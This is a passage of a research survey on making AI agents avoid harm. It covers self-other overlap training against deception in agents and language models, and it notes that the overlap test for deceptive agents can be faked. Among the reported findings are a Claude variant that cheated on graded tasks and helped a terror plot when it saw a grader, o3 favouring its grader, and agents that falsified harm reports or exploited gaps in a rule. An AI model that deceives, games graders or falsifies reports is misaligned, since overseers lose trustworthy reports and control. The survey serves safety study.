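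Each agent's policy is a network that has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs a velocity. Carauleanu and colleagues trained two versions of the blue agent for 40,000 episodes each. The honest version earned reward for being near the goal and moved straight to it. The deceptive version earned reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark. This directly encouraged harm, because the blue agent had an incentive to lead the red agent to the fake, leave it trapped there and go on to the goal.

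Overlap training then ran for 10,000 episodes, starting from the deceptive version and still using the deceptive reward. Whenever the blue agent could not see the red agent, the program ran the blue network on its current observation to get the "self" activations. It then edited the observation to put the red agent in view, without changing the game, and ran the network again to get the "other" activations. After each update to reduce the overlap loss, it applied the ordinary update for the reward.

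To judge the result, Carauleanu and colleagues counted deceptive moves, meaning moves towards the fake landmark while the red agent was in view. A blue agent heading for the goal may also be moving towards the fake if the two lie in nearly the same direction, so they used two thresholds. A move counts as deceptive if the blue agent's speed towards the fake exceeds the first threshold and the cosine of the angle between the directions to the two landmarks is below the second. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and the blue agent is moving towards the fake at a speed of 0.8. If the goal lies at a right angle to the fake, the cosine is 0 and the move counts. If the goal is only 20 degrees away, the cosine is 0.94 and the move doesn't count. They repeated the count over a grid of thresholds so that the result would not depend on one choice.

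Across eight random seeds, the agents with overlap training behaved much more like the honest version than the deceptive one, and they made fewer deceptive moves at most of the thresholds. The paper doesn't report how often the red agent ended up trapped or how much reward each version earned. The experiment therefore shows a large change in how the blue agent moved, even though the reward still favoured the old behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much harm the change prevented.

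### Concern or inattention

Training for overlap could have changed the blue agent's behaviour without giving it anything like concern for the red agent. The two observations in each pair differed in whether the red agent was in view, and when it was out of view, the two inputs for its position were set to 0. A network that gave these inputs no weight would produce identical activations in both passes, so its overlap loss would be 0. Luring the red agent depends on knowing where it is, so a blue agent that stopped responding to the red agent's position would go straight to the goal, as the honest version does.

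The performance term fits this explanation. It keeps the blue agent's movement close to that of the deceptive version, and the program appears to apply it to the unedited observation, in which the red agent is out of view. The deceptive version has nobody to lure in that situation, so the term preserves its behaviour when alone, and the overlap term extends that behaviour to times when the red agent is in view. If the program applied the performance term with the red agent in view, the term would preserve the deception.

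Ignoring others prevents harm that requires the learner to take account of its victim, but it makes collateral harm more likely. Suppose a designer trained the cleaning robot on the same kind of pair, with the empty room as the "self" input and the same room with the cat in it as the "other" input. Overlap training would push the robot to move as if the cat were not there, so it would run into the cat more often.

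A better pair would match the learner next to a danger with the co-player next to the same danger. If the learner had come to avoid the danger for itself, it might then keep its co-player away from it too. The trap game cannot test this because the fake landmark traps only the red agent, so the blue agent has no aversion to the trap that could carry over.

Carauleanu and colleagues also used overlap to tell the deceptive and honest versions apart before any overlap training. They predicted that the deceptive version would have the lower average overlap. With 100 to 500 episodes per seed, this identified the deceptive version 94% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With more than 500 episodes, it was right every time, including in a test with 1,500 seeds. They suggest that overlap could help identify deceptive agents because it is hard to fake.

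The result is clear for these two agents, but low overlap may only show that an agent responds to others. An agent that waited for a slower companion, or steered around it, would also have low overlap. The measure is also easy to fake. In networks like these, dividing all the hidden activations by ten and multiplying the final weights by ten doesn't change the agent's movements, but it reduces the mean squared difference to a hundredth, so a deceptive agent would appear to have high overlap.

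### Three language models and a burglar

In the language-model test, the model reads a short story in which it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. The model and Bob both want to steal the expensive item, and the story ends with Bob asking where it is. Recommending the room with the cheap item counts as deception.

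Carauleanu and colleagues wrote three templates for the training pairs. In one half of each pair, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other half, Bob intends to steal the item and the model has to recommend a room to him. Training reduced the difference between the two halves' activations at the output of a single attention layer, a part of a language model that combines information from different words. The training and test questions had no items or rooms in common. The researchers trained each of the three models five times and tested each trained version on 250 questions. Training all three took about 65 minutes on one processor.

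The table shows the results before and after overlap training. The first four rows give the share of deceptive answers, the fifth gives the score out of 10 on a general test of ability, and the last gives accuracy on a question about Bob's beliefs.

| Test | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
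| Seven rewordings of it, on average | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Treasure Hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape Room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| General ability (MT-Bench) | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |
| Perspectives | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference, as 73.2% of Mistral's answers and all the answers from the other two were still deceptive. Overlap training reduced deception much more. The rewordings changed Bob's name, replaced stealing with wanting, or asked which room the model would mention instead of recommend. Treasure Hunt and Escape Room tell different stories, but in both the model can keep a hidden object for itself by misleading Bob.

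The two larger models answered honestly in nearly all the new stories. Mistral, the smallest, still deceived Bob in Treasure Hunt after training, so what it learned from the burglar templates did not transfer. Carauleanu and colleagues conclude that larger models gain most. But the three models come from different families and had different training settings, so size may not be the reason.

Mistral's other results are hard to interpret because its deception rate was often near chance before training. A model that picks a room at random would be deceptive half the time, and Mistral gave between 40% and 54% deceptive answers on four of the seven rewordings. The researchers had to tell it how to begin its answer to get it to deceive Bob more often than chance. An earlier abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives its deception rate as 95.2% before training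 and 15.9% after, so the starting rate seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

The two larger models lost a little general ability, about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Mistral lost none.

### Honesty about a room is not harmlessness

All these tests measure deception in a few closely related stories. They don't measure theft, injury, obstruction or neglect, and an agent can do all of these without lying. In the burglar story, the honest answer helps Bob, the burglar, to steal and leaves the owner of the espresso machine worse off. Nothing in the training pairs concerns the owner.

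The models may also have learned something simpler than honesty. When a thief recommends a room to itself, the natural answer is the room with the valuable item, so training on pairs of thieves could teach a model to name that room whoever is asking. The sample answers from Mistral are consistent with this. After training, its answer sent Bob to the right room, but the reason given was that the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy to mislead people. Nothing in the story suggests a decoy, and the explanation doesn't mention being fair to Bob. A better test would have Bob looking for the plastic fork. If a model still sent him to the espresso machine, it would have learned to name the room with the valuable item rather than answer his question.

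### Who gets the sandwich

Critics of the method object that an assistant must tell self and other apart to be useful. Someone who asks an assistant for a sandwich doesn't want the assistant to make one for itself. If a network processed "the person is hungry" exactly as it processed "I am hungry", it would respond to both in the same way, so a robot that plugs itself in when its battery is low might also plug itself in when its owner needs food. The perspective swap has a related weakness, because it judges the cat's room by the robot's preference for cold, but a robot using the swap still distinguishes itself from the cat.

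Carauleanu and colleagues reply that overlap training should remove only the distinctions that a task doesn't need, because the performance term preserves the rest. To see how the two terms interact, suppose an assistant eats a sandwich when a certain activation is 1 and hands it over when the activation is −1. Before overlap training, the activation is 1 when the sandwich is meant for the assistant and −1 when it is meant for the person. The overlap term pulls the two values together, while the performance term, averaged over both cases, pulls them back toward 1 and −1. With equal weights, the values settle at 0.2 and −0.2. If the overlap term has a tenth of the weight, they settle at 0.71 and −0.71.

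The performance term therefore protects the distinction only as far as its weight allows, so the designer must again choose a weight. A more serious problem is that the term preserves whatever the agent did before, good or bad. The assistant can use the difference between what it knows and what Bob knows both to serve him and to lie to him. In the trap game, the designers could avoid this problem by preserving only the agent's behaviour when it was alone. But an assistant does most of its work for other people, and its behaviour when alone is a poor guide to how it should serve them.

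The language models were trained without a performance term, so the evidence that they could still tell themselves from Bob comes from the Perspectives test. In this test, the model and Bob have each found the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time, so the models had not completely confused self and other. This is probably because training changed the output of only one attention layer. Each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers have produced, so information about who is who can bypass the altered layer.

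The test is about what Bob believes, though, while the sandwich objection is about what the model does for somebody whose wishes differ from its own. In every story used to measure deception, the model and Bob wanted the same thing. Until somebody tests a model on people who want something else, the objection applies to any stronger version of the training. Carauleanu and colleagues expect larger experiments with language models to include a performance term. They also suggest increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and its user's, but acknowledge that this would need careful balancing in tasks that depend on the difference.

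### Mirror neurons in a small network

Overlap can also arise without anybody training for it. Mirror neurons, first identified in macaque monkeys, fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for a counterpart in small artificial networks. In the game Frog and Toad, two characters hop across rough ground that drains their energy. A character with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or its partner helps. Each depends on the other because the scene moves forward only if both keep moving.

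Wyrick generated about six million game states, wrote a function that labelled each one with roughly the best move for Frog, and used supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning to train the networks to predict the labels. The possible moves were to hop, jump for a fly, leap over bad ground or help Toad. Wyrick then measured how much each neuron's average activation rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and took the smaller increase as its mirror score. In one network, a neuron averaged 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was and 0.039 when Toad was, so its score was the increase for Toad, 0.037. Four of the 17 neurons in the first hidden layer showed this pattern.

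Wyrick concludes that such patterns could give AI systems an intrinsic motive to cooperate, but the connections inside the network complicate this. The four mirror neurons fed most strongly into a unit that mainly made Frog leap, which protects Frog but does nothing for Toad. Another unit made Frog help, and its only positive inputs came from neurons that responded much more to Toad's distress than to Frog's. A third unit also led to helping and drew on both kinds of neuron, but its strongest input came from a neuron that responded mainly to Toad's distress. Wyrick attributes the leaping to the mirror neurons' failure to distinguish Frog's distress from Toad's, and suggests that the network defaults to protecting itself in this uncertain state.

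This is a small version of the sandwich problem, because a network has to identify who is in distress before it can help, and a signal that means only "somebody is in distress" can lead to escape as easily as to rescue. The evidence for these circuits consists of connection strengths and average activations in one network. That network also learned to help because its training labels specified helping, so it can't show whether mirror neurons create a motive to help.

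The mirror scores peaked early in training, once the networks were reasonably accurate, and then fell steadily as accuracy improved. Overlap that arises by itself may therefore be temporary, and networks could also unlearn overlap that a designer trains in.

### Finding the right activations

In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (August 2026) called the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven". They also objected that it depends on accurately identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others.

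In the language-model experiments, Carauleanu and colleagues trained layer 19 in Mistral, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 57 in CalmeRys, and gave no rule for choosing them. They also measured whether overlap had spread through each model by comparing activations in its feed-forward layers, the parts that process each word separately. The mean squared difference fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, although the model's deception rate dropped from 100% to 9.4%, so this measure is not a reliable guide to what the training did. The researchers then looked at Gemma's attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Attention layers may be the right place to look, but the researchers chose them after the first measure had shown no change.

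The designer also has to supply the pairs. Carauleanu and colleagues criticise Empathic DQN for relying on hand-coded mechanisms, but their own method needed a program to edit the blue agent's observations and people to write the prompts about Bob. They recognise that a model might become inconsistent only on the training prompts while its wider representations stay the same. To address this, they suggest adding rephrasings and translations. They also mention that a model might deceive itself and so give false answers that match its internal state.

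Kuhn and colleagues propose to start a step earlier, by having a system work out for itself which things around it are agents. The system uses a trained agent's way of acting as a template and looks for movements in the environment that a similar agent could have produced. In a test on a 15 × 15 grid, the template came from an agent that had learned to collect food. The system then watched another agent walk to one edge of the grid and a decoy move at random, without being told which was the agent. After 35 episodes, its imitation of the edge-seeking agent performed almost as well as the agent itself.

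This could eventually tell a designer where to find the "other" in a pair, but so far the system only infers what another agent is doing and has no incentive to act in that agent's interest. Kuhn and colleagues plan to combine the inferred policy with the system's own. Inferring another agent's policy and values from its behaviour is close to inverse reinforcement learning, so fixing this weakness of overlap training may bring back a method it avoids.

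### An unchanged reward and no harm signal

In the trap game, overlap training doesn't change the reward, limit the agent's actions or infer anyone's goals. It comes closer to the strict reading of "without reward shaping" than any method based on an intrinsic reward.

| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap training in the trap game | Its own return, while a second loss pulls its activations together | Nowhere | Nobody directly, though the designer chose the pairs of observations |
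| Overlap training of language models | No reward, because training only reduces the overlap loss | Nowhere | Nobody directly, though the designer wrote the pairs of prompts |
| Networks with mirror neurons (Wyrick) | Agreement with labelled moves | The labels, which include helping | The author of the labels |

The method still falls short of the strict reading, because the agent is trained on a second loss that competes with the reward, and the weight of that loss affects how much reward the agent gives up. A sceptic could call this second loss a constraint, although it restricts what the network computes and leaves every action available.

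The overlap loss compares activations and doesn't depend on what happens to the red agent, so Balogh's theorem essentially still applies. Suppose the fake landmark recharged the red agent's battery instead of trapping it, while every observation, movement and reward stayed the same. Training would run as before, and the blue agent would learn to stop leading the red agent to the charger.

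## Whether the concern survives further learning

Steven Byrnes argues that self-other overlap is a mistake by the standard of the agent's own reward, and that further learning will remove it. If he is right, the problem affects every method that puts concern for others into the network but not into whatever the network learns from.

### Joe's cookie

Byrnes imagines an agent that learns values by temporal-difference learning. It correctly values "I am about to eat a cookie" at 10, because eating one gives it a reward of 10. It values "Joe is about to eat a cookie" at 2, only because its network represents Joe and itself in partly the same way. But when Joe eats the cookie, the agent's reward is 0.

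Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing else follows the cookie. The first error is 0 − 2 = −2, so the value of Joe's cookie falls by 0.2 to 1.8. Each update multiplies the value by 0.9, so it is 0.70 after 10 updates and below 0.2 after 22. The value of the agent's own cookie stays at 10. The agent has learned to tell Joe from itself, and it now places little value on Joe eating.

An agent with frozen weights keeps whatever concern for others it had at deployment, whereas Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that human desires change through continuous learning.

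The agent also has to experience an outcome to correct the value it gives it, which matters more for harm than for cookies. Suppose pushing Joe aside would earn the agent 1 and walking round him earns 0.9, but overlap makes the agent value pushing at −2. Without exploration, the agent always walks round and never learns that pushing earns more. If exploration makes it push Joe once in 100 encounters, it needs 33 pushes, or about 3,300 encounters, before it values pushing above walking round. Overlap may therefore keep an agent from harming others for longer than it keeps the agent helping them, though exploration eventually removes both effects.

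### Could people's attitude to risk explain it?

Carauleanu accepts that agents have an incentive to unlearn overlap, but expects stronger incentives to preserve it, since people do not lose their empathy altogether. One suggestion is that if people, like monkeys, overvalue small gambles, the appeal of a friend's cookie might survive the small disappointment that follows. Monkeys gamble for small amounts of juice but avoid gambling for large ones. Carauleanu also argues that overlap supports itself, because an agent that wants to survive would, through overlap, want others to survive too, and would want any successor it built to share that preference.

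Byrnes responds to the point about risk with an example set at a buffet. You love chocolate chip cookies, don't care for peanut butter cookies that look identical, and quite like brownies. A sign says the cookies contain peanut butter, and a trusted friend who has just eaten one confirms it, so you take a brownie. You would do so even if you liked gambling, because you are almost certain the cookies contain peanut butter. You can be even more certain that Joe eating a cookie is not you eating one.

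People keep caring about their friends, so Byrnes concludes that the brain must have a special mechanism that stops the unlearning. Carauleanu agrees that one probably exists but still thinks risk tolerance could be part of it. The argument about successors does not depend on risk, but it applies only to an agent that can plan its own later training and still has the concern.

### Putting the concern into the reward

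Byrnes's later work on sympathy reward proposes a mechanism by which the concern could survive further learning. On this account, a desire lasts only if it reflects a lasting pattern in the reward, and the brain gives reward when a friend seems happy. If seeing Joe eat gives the agent a sympathy reward of 2 and the learned value is also 2, the prediction error is 2 − 2 = 0, so the value stays at 2 however long training continues.

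Whether the concern survives depends on which part of the system treats Joe's cookie like the agent's own. If the value function does, each reward of 0 corrects its estimate and the concern fades. If the system that issues the reward does, the agent receives the reward and there is no error to correct. Byrnes places this generalisation in learned predictors that feed a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

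In self-referenced reward, the resemblance is also in the reward model. That model never trains on an example in which Joe eats and the agent gets nothing, so its training does not push it to unlearn the resemblance.

A lasting reward can still encourage harm. According to *Social drives 1*, the same circuit can treat another person as a friend or an enemy, and when it treats them as an enemy, their suffering becomes pleasant. A designer who copies this mechanism is also modifying the reward.

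### How people learn to spare others pain

Research on people suggests that outcomes for someone else can drive learning. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood and colleagues (2020) had people learn which choices would spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. Model-free learning repeats whatever has worked before, as Q-learning does, while model-based learning works out where each choice will lead. Participants relied more on model-free learning when the shocks would go to the stranger, and their brain activity tracked prediction errors.

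In the cookie example, the agent's concern fades because the only error it learns from is its own disappointment. The people in this study also learned from whether the stranger fared better or worse than expected, and such errors maintain concern. The study doesn't show whether this signal evolved or was learned, for instance from others' approval. Model-free learning also adapts slowly, so a habit that once spared someone pain may continue after it starts causing pain.

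### Repeated signals and single edits

The methods for avoiding harm differ in whether the co-player enters every update or only changes the network once.

| Method | How the co-player enters | If training continues on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective swap | The algorithm evaluates the co-player's situation again at every update | The concern lasts as long as the designer keeps the term |
| Homeostatic coupling, or a reward for the co-player's options | The reward depends on the co-player's state at every step | The concern lasts, unless the agent learns to distort its measure of that state |
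| Learned harm penalty | A predictor adjusts the reward at every step | The concern lasts only if the predictor stays accurate |
| Overlap training | A second loss pulls the activations together | The overlap lasts while the loss runs, and then nothing maintains it |
| A disposition from earlier training | Only through the starting parameters | The concern wears away where harm pays |

In the trap game, the overlap loss ran throughout the 10,000 episodes, so the result shows that overlap can persist despite a contrary reward while the designer keeps applying the loss. It doesn't show whether overlap would last afterwards. Testing that would require switching off the loss and continuing to train with the deceptive reward, perhaps for 40,000 episodes, as long as the training that first taught the agent to deceive. Carauleanu and colleagues gave the language models no further training after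 the overlap training, so those results don't test persistence either.

In the cookie example, suppose that in every round the reward moves each value a tenth of the way towards the reward the agent actually gets, and overlap moves each value a twentieth of the way towards the other. The value of the agent's own cookie settles at 7.5 and that of Joe's at 2.5, so the agent keeps some concern for Joe but undervalues its own cookie. Once the overlap updates stop, the value of its own cookie returns to 10, and that of Joe's falls below 0.2 after 24 more updates.

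### What later training leaves alone

The cookie example assumes that Joe keeps eating cookies in front of the agent. Many kinds of later training don't involve an earlier concern, so the concern can persist through them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them to reach a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. In test mazes containing two objects, the agents still valued features of their first goal, including features that the second goal lacked.

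The first object never appeared in the second stage of these runs, so the agent lost no reward by valuing it and had no errors from which to correct that value. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. A designer who wants concern to last would do well to teach it early and repeat the situations that call for it.

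Something similar seems to happen in language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the ordinary version did. It helped with the plot only when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and could clearly see a grader. The model still followed its earlier training except in situations that resembled those where it had been rewarded for acting against it.

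Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to make good behaviour harder to remove. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. When they later trained the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its scores on alignment tests fell less than those of a model trained without the conversations. They say more work is needed to isolate the cause. Their method modifies the reward, since it rewards the traits directly.

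### Which traits training spreads

Several papers from late 2026 turn the question of survival into mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also describes how a trait changes during training. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which one update changes the probability of that output. The average level of the trait then changes by

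ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and whatever the update reinforces. The second term accounts for changes in the trait score of the same output, and it is zero when the score depends only on the output.

Suppose a robot walks round its co-player in half of its runs. Walking round takes longer, so an update multiplies the probability of each considerate run by 0.9 and of every other run by 1.1. The covariance between being considerate and this multiplier is 0.5 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.05, and the share of considerate runs falls from 50% to 45%. If walking round took no longer, the share would on average stay at 50%. Training therefore removes consideration where harming others increases reward, and on average leaves it unchanged where harm has no effect on reward. Where considerate runs earn more reward for other reasons, training makes consideration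 more common even though the reward doesn't measure it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, this tendency stayed near zero. The equation's estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change.

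In a simpler simulation, a trait that tended to accompany poor answers declined, even though the reward did not directly depend on it. A trait that no output displayed could not grow, no matter how much reward it would have earned. An agent must therefore already have some concern before training can spread it.

The equation can explain changes but not forecast them, because it compares the model before and after an update. Its second term also need not be zero here, because self-other overlap is a property of activations, which an update can alter even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Soubki and colleagues also tracked internal features, but they kept that term at zero by training only the layers above the one they measured. A designer who wants to know whether overlap is surviving would have to keep measuring activations as well as behaviour.

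The starting point also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect: in the simplest policy-gradient model, an update strengthens an action in proportion to how often the agent already takes it. Suppose an agent succeeds considerately in 60% of its runs, succeeds inconsiderately in 10% and fails in 30%, with a reward of 1 for success. The average reward is 0.7, so both successful strategies beat it by 0.3. But the update strengthens the considerate one by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the other by only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the considerate strategy pulls further ahead even though both receive the same reward. If being considerate lowers the reward, however, the inconsiderate strategy eventually overtakes it.

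Varied training may favour reward-seeking over concern for others. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking that starts out very rare still comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Concern for others increases reward in some environments and reduces it in others, so it would be at a disadvantage against a strategy that earns reward in all of them.

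The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with what it believed its grader wanted as reinforcement learning progressed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

### Protecting the judgement of harm

Balogh takes a different approach, which is to stop the agent's own reward from updating the network that grades actions for the veto.

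In one experiment, Balogh gave a supervising network a faulty rule, too cautious in one place and incomplete in another, and let three kinds of agent learn from it. Agents with a frozen measure of harm kept both faults. Agents whose measure learned only from what happened to the person corrected both. Agents whose measure also learned from their own reward corrected the excessive caution, but in four runs out of five they exploited the gap in the rule.

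A measure can tolerate some bad teaching, and Balogh calculates how much. Each update moves the grade v a fraction α of the way towards its label y:

v ← (1 − α)v + αy

The grade therefore settles at y. Suppose a fraction f of the teaching comes from a source that assigns the grade λ to an action whose true grade is ℓ. The label is then effectively (1 − f)ℓ + fλ. With the veto's cut-off at ½, the measure ends up permitting a harmful action when

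f ≥ (½ − ℓ) / (λ − ℓ)

The most misleading source grades everything as 1, or perfectly fine. A missed request for water has a true grade of 0.2, so the measure allows missed requests once this source supplies more than 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the teaching. Handing over poisoned water has a true grade of 0, so the threshold is 50%. A trained network matched both figures to within 0.003. Less misleading sources have to supply more of the teaching to have the same effect. For a source that graded everything as 0.6, the thresholds would be 75% for missed requests and 83% for poisoning.

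Balogh also found that the measure can fail over time. Supervision by the network ended after 16 updates, and the agent raised its reward on its own task from 2 to 60 without causing any avoidable harm. Balogh then mixed in the source that approves of everything. When that source supplied 25% of the teaching, the grade for a missed request rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and no decision changed. At 40%, the grade rose toward 0.52 and crossed 0.5 after 27 updates.

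In the runs where the threshold fell, the policy did not start making frequent harmful choices until 129 to 535 updates later, because it took that long to discover the newly permitted action. So a designer who watched only for harm would notice the failure long after it happened.

### Accepting only safe updates

An agent that keeps learning may also change its internal features until they no longer distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. Balogh's algorithm checks for this after every proposed update by searching for new output weights, limited in size, that would still separate the permitted actions from the forbidden ones by a set margin. If it finds none, it halves the update and tries again. If every smaller update also fails, it keeps the old network.

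Suppose a single internal feature separates the harmless action, where its value is d, from the harmful one, where it is −d. With a margin of 0.5, the output weight must be at least 0.5/d, which is 1 when d is 0.5 and 5 when d is 0.1. If the weight is limited to 5, the algorithm rejects any update that brings d below 0.1. Without a limit, it would accept ever larger weights, and a tiny disturbance in the feature could then reverse the decision.

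Balogh tested the rule by training networks to bring the features for a harmful word and a harmless one closer together while they learned another task. In all three runs, the protected networks kept every required judgement, and their error on the other task still fell from 0.21–0.25 to 0.03–0.05. In one run, the algorithm rejected 72 of 120 updates. Unprotected networks made up to 18 wrong judgements. Two of them forbade every available action in some situations, and the third permitted the harmful word.

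These results come from a world small enough for Balogh to list every kind of situation in advance, and the guarantee holds only in that world. When two people ask for water at once with two steps left, the agent needs both steps to serve them and has none left for its own task. The original measure accounts for only one of the requests, so it permits the task.

The agent also has to learn the measure from the person's actual state. Balogh added an action that hid missed requests by falsifying the report. Agents that learned from reports used it almost constantly and caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, while the reports showed none. Agents that learned from the person's observed state stayed at the unavoidable rate of 0.012.

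The protection depends on a veto over actions and a limit on learning, and both are constraints. A designer could protect self-other overlap in the same way, by rejecting any reward-driven update that pushed the activations for self and other too far apart. The reward would stay the same, but the designer would have to choose the limit and enforce it for as long as the agent learned.

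## Avoiding harm because it does not pay

When harming others raises the learner's return, further learning gradually removes its concern for them. But when co-players can retaliate, warn others or leave, harm may lower the return, and training on the unchanged reward can then be enough to stop the harm.

### What retaliation costs a defector

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator is profitable harm because it raises the learner's reward by 2 and lowers the partner's by 3. In a single round, defecting always gives the learner a higher reward than cooperating.

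Repetition can change this. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. A learner that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A learner that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

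Garrido-Merchán calculates the values around this threshold. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67. At 0.5 both are worth 6, and at 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Two experiments with the same algorithm can therefore produce opposite results if they use different discount factors.

When retaliation is milder, a learner needs a higher discount factor γ to prefer cooperation. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it punishes one defection for only one round. A learner can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns it 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on. Alternating earns more than steady cooperation when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, the discounted return is 7.81 for alternating and 7.5 for cooperating.

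Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that it will happen or be fair. According to the folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than it could secure against a hostile partner. In this game that minimum is 1, so the players could sustain 3 each, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. They also need some memory, because policies that ignore past rounds can sustain only mutual defection.

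### Why independent learners rarely get there

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of agents that each followed the gradient of their own return. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection gave each −2. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got −3. Grim trigger again makes cooperation stable when γ is at least 0.5, and γ was 0.96. The agents nevertheless averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost permanent defection.

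They fail because a learner has no reason to avoid defecting unless its partner already retaliates, and an untrained partner moves more or less at random, whatever the learner did last. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner facing a partner that cooperates half the time gets 1.5 on average from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both players drift towards defection. Once both defect, a player that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Neither player has a reason to learn to retaliate, because retaliation helps only by changing the partner's later behaviour, and each learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

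This outcome is common but not inevitable. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning against a copy of itself can converge to Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round. For some discount factors and exploration rates, permanent defection and grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects, are both stable. How gradually the learners revise their policies then affects which one they reach, and slower revision can favour either. Whether two such learners avoid harming each other may therefore depend on settings chosen without considering harm.

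### Opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learner that takes its partner's learning into account, which they called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). It was the origin of opponent shaping, the practice of choosing one's own behaviour partly for its effect on what a co-player learns. An ordinary learner updates the parameters θ₁ of its policy by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

where V₁ is its return, ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. A LOLA learner maximises the return it would get after its co-player's next update. If the co-player, with parameters θ₂ and return V₂, takes an ordinary step of size η, the rule becomes

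θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term multiplies how much the learner gains when the co-player's policy changes by how much the learner's policy can alter the direction of that change.

An invented example shows why this favours retaliation. Let θ₁ be how readily the learner retaliates and θ₂ how readily the co-player cooperates. Each extra unit of retaliation currently lowers the learner's return by 1, so an ordinary learner gives it up. But it also raises the co-player's gain from cooperating by 4, and each extra unit of cooperation raises the learner's return by 3. With η = 0.1, the added term is 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2. This is larger than the loss of 1, so the learner becomes readier to retaliate, and the co-player's next update moves towards cooperation.

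In the experiment with payoffs from −3 to 0, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. They played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, against 20.8% for ordinary learners. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA learners in Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent each earn 1 for picking up any coin, but lose 2 when the other agent picks up a coin of their colour. Ordinary learners took every coin they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour, although the other coins were worth just as much to them.

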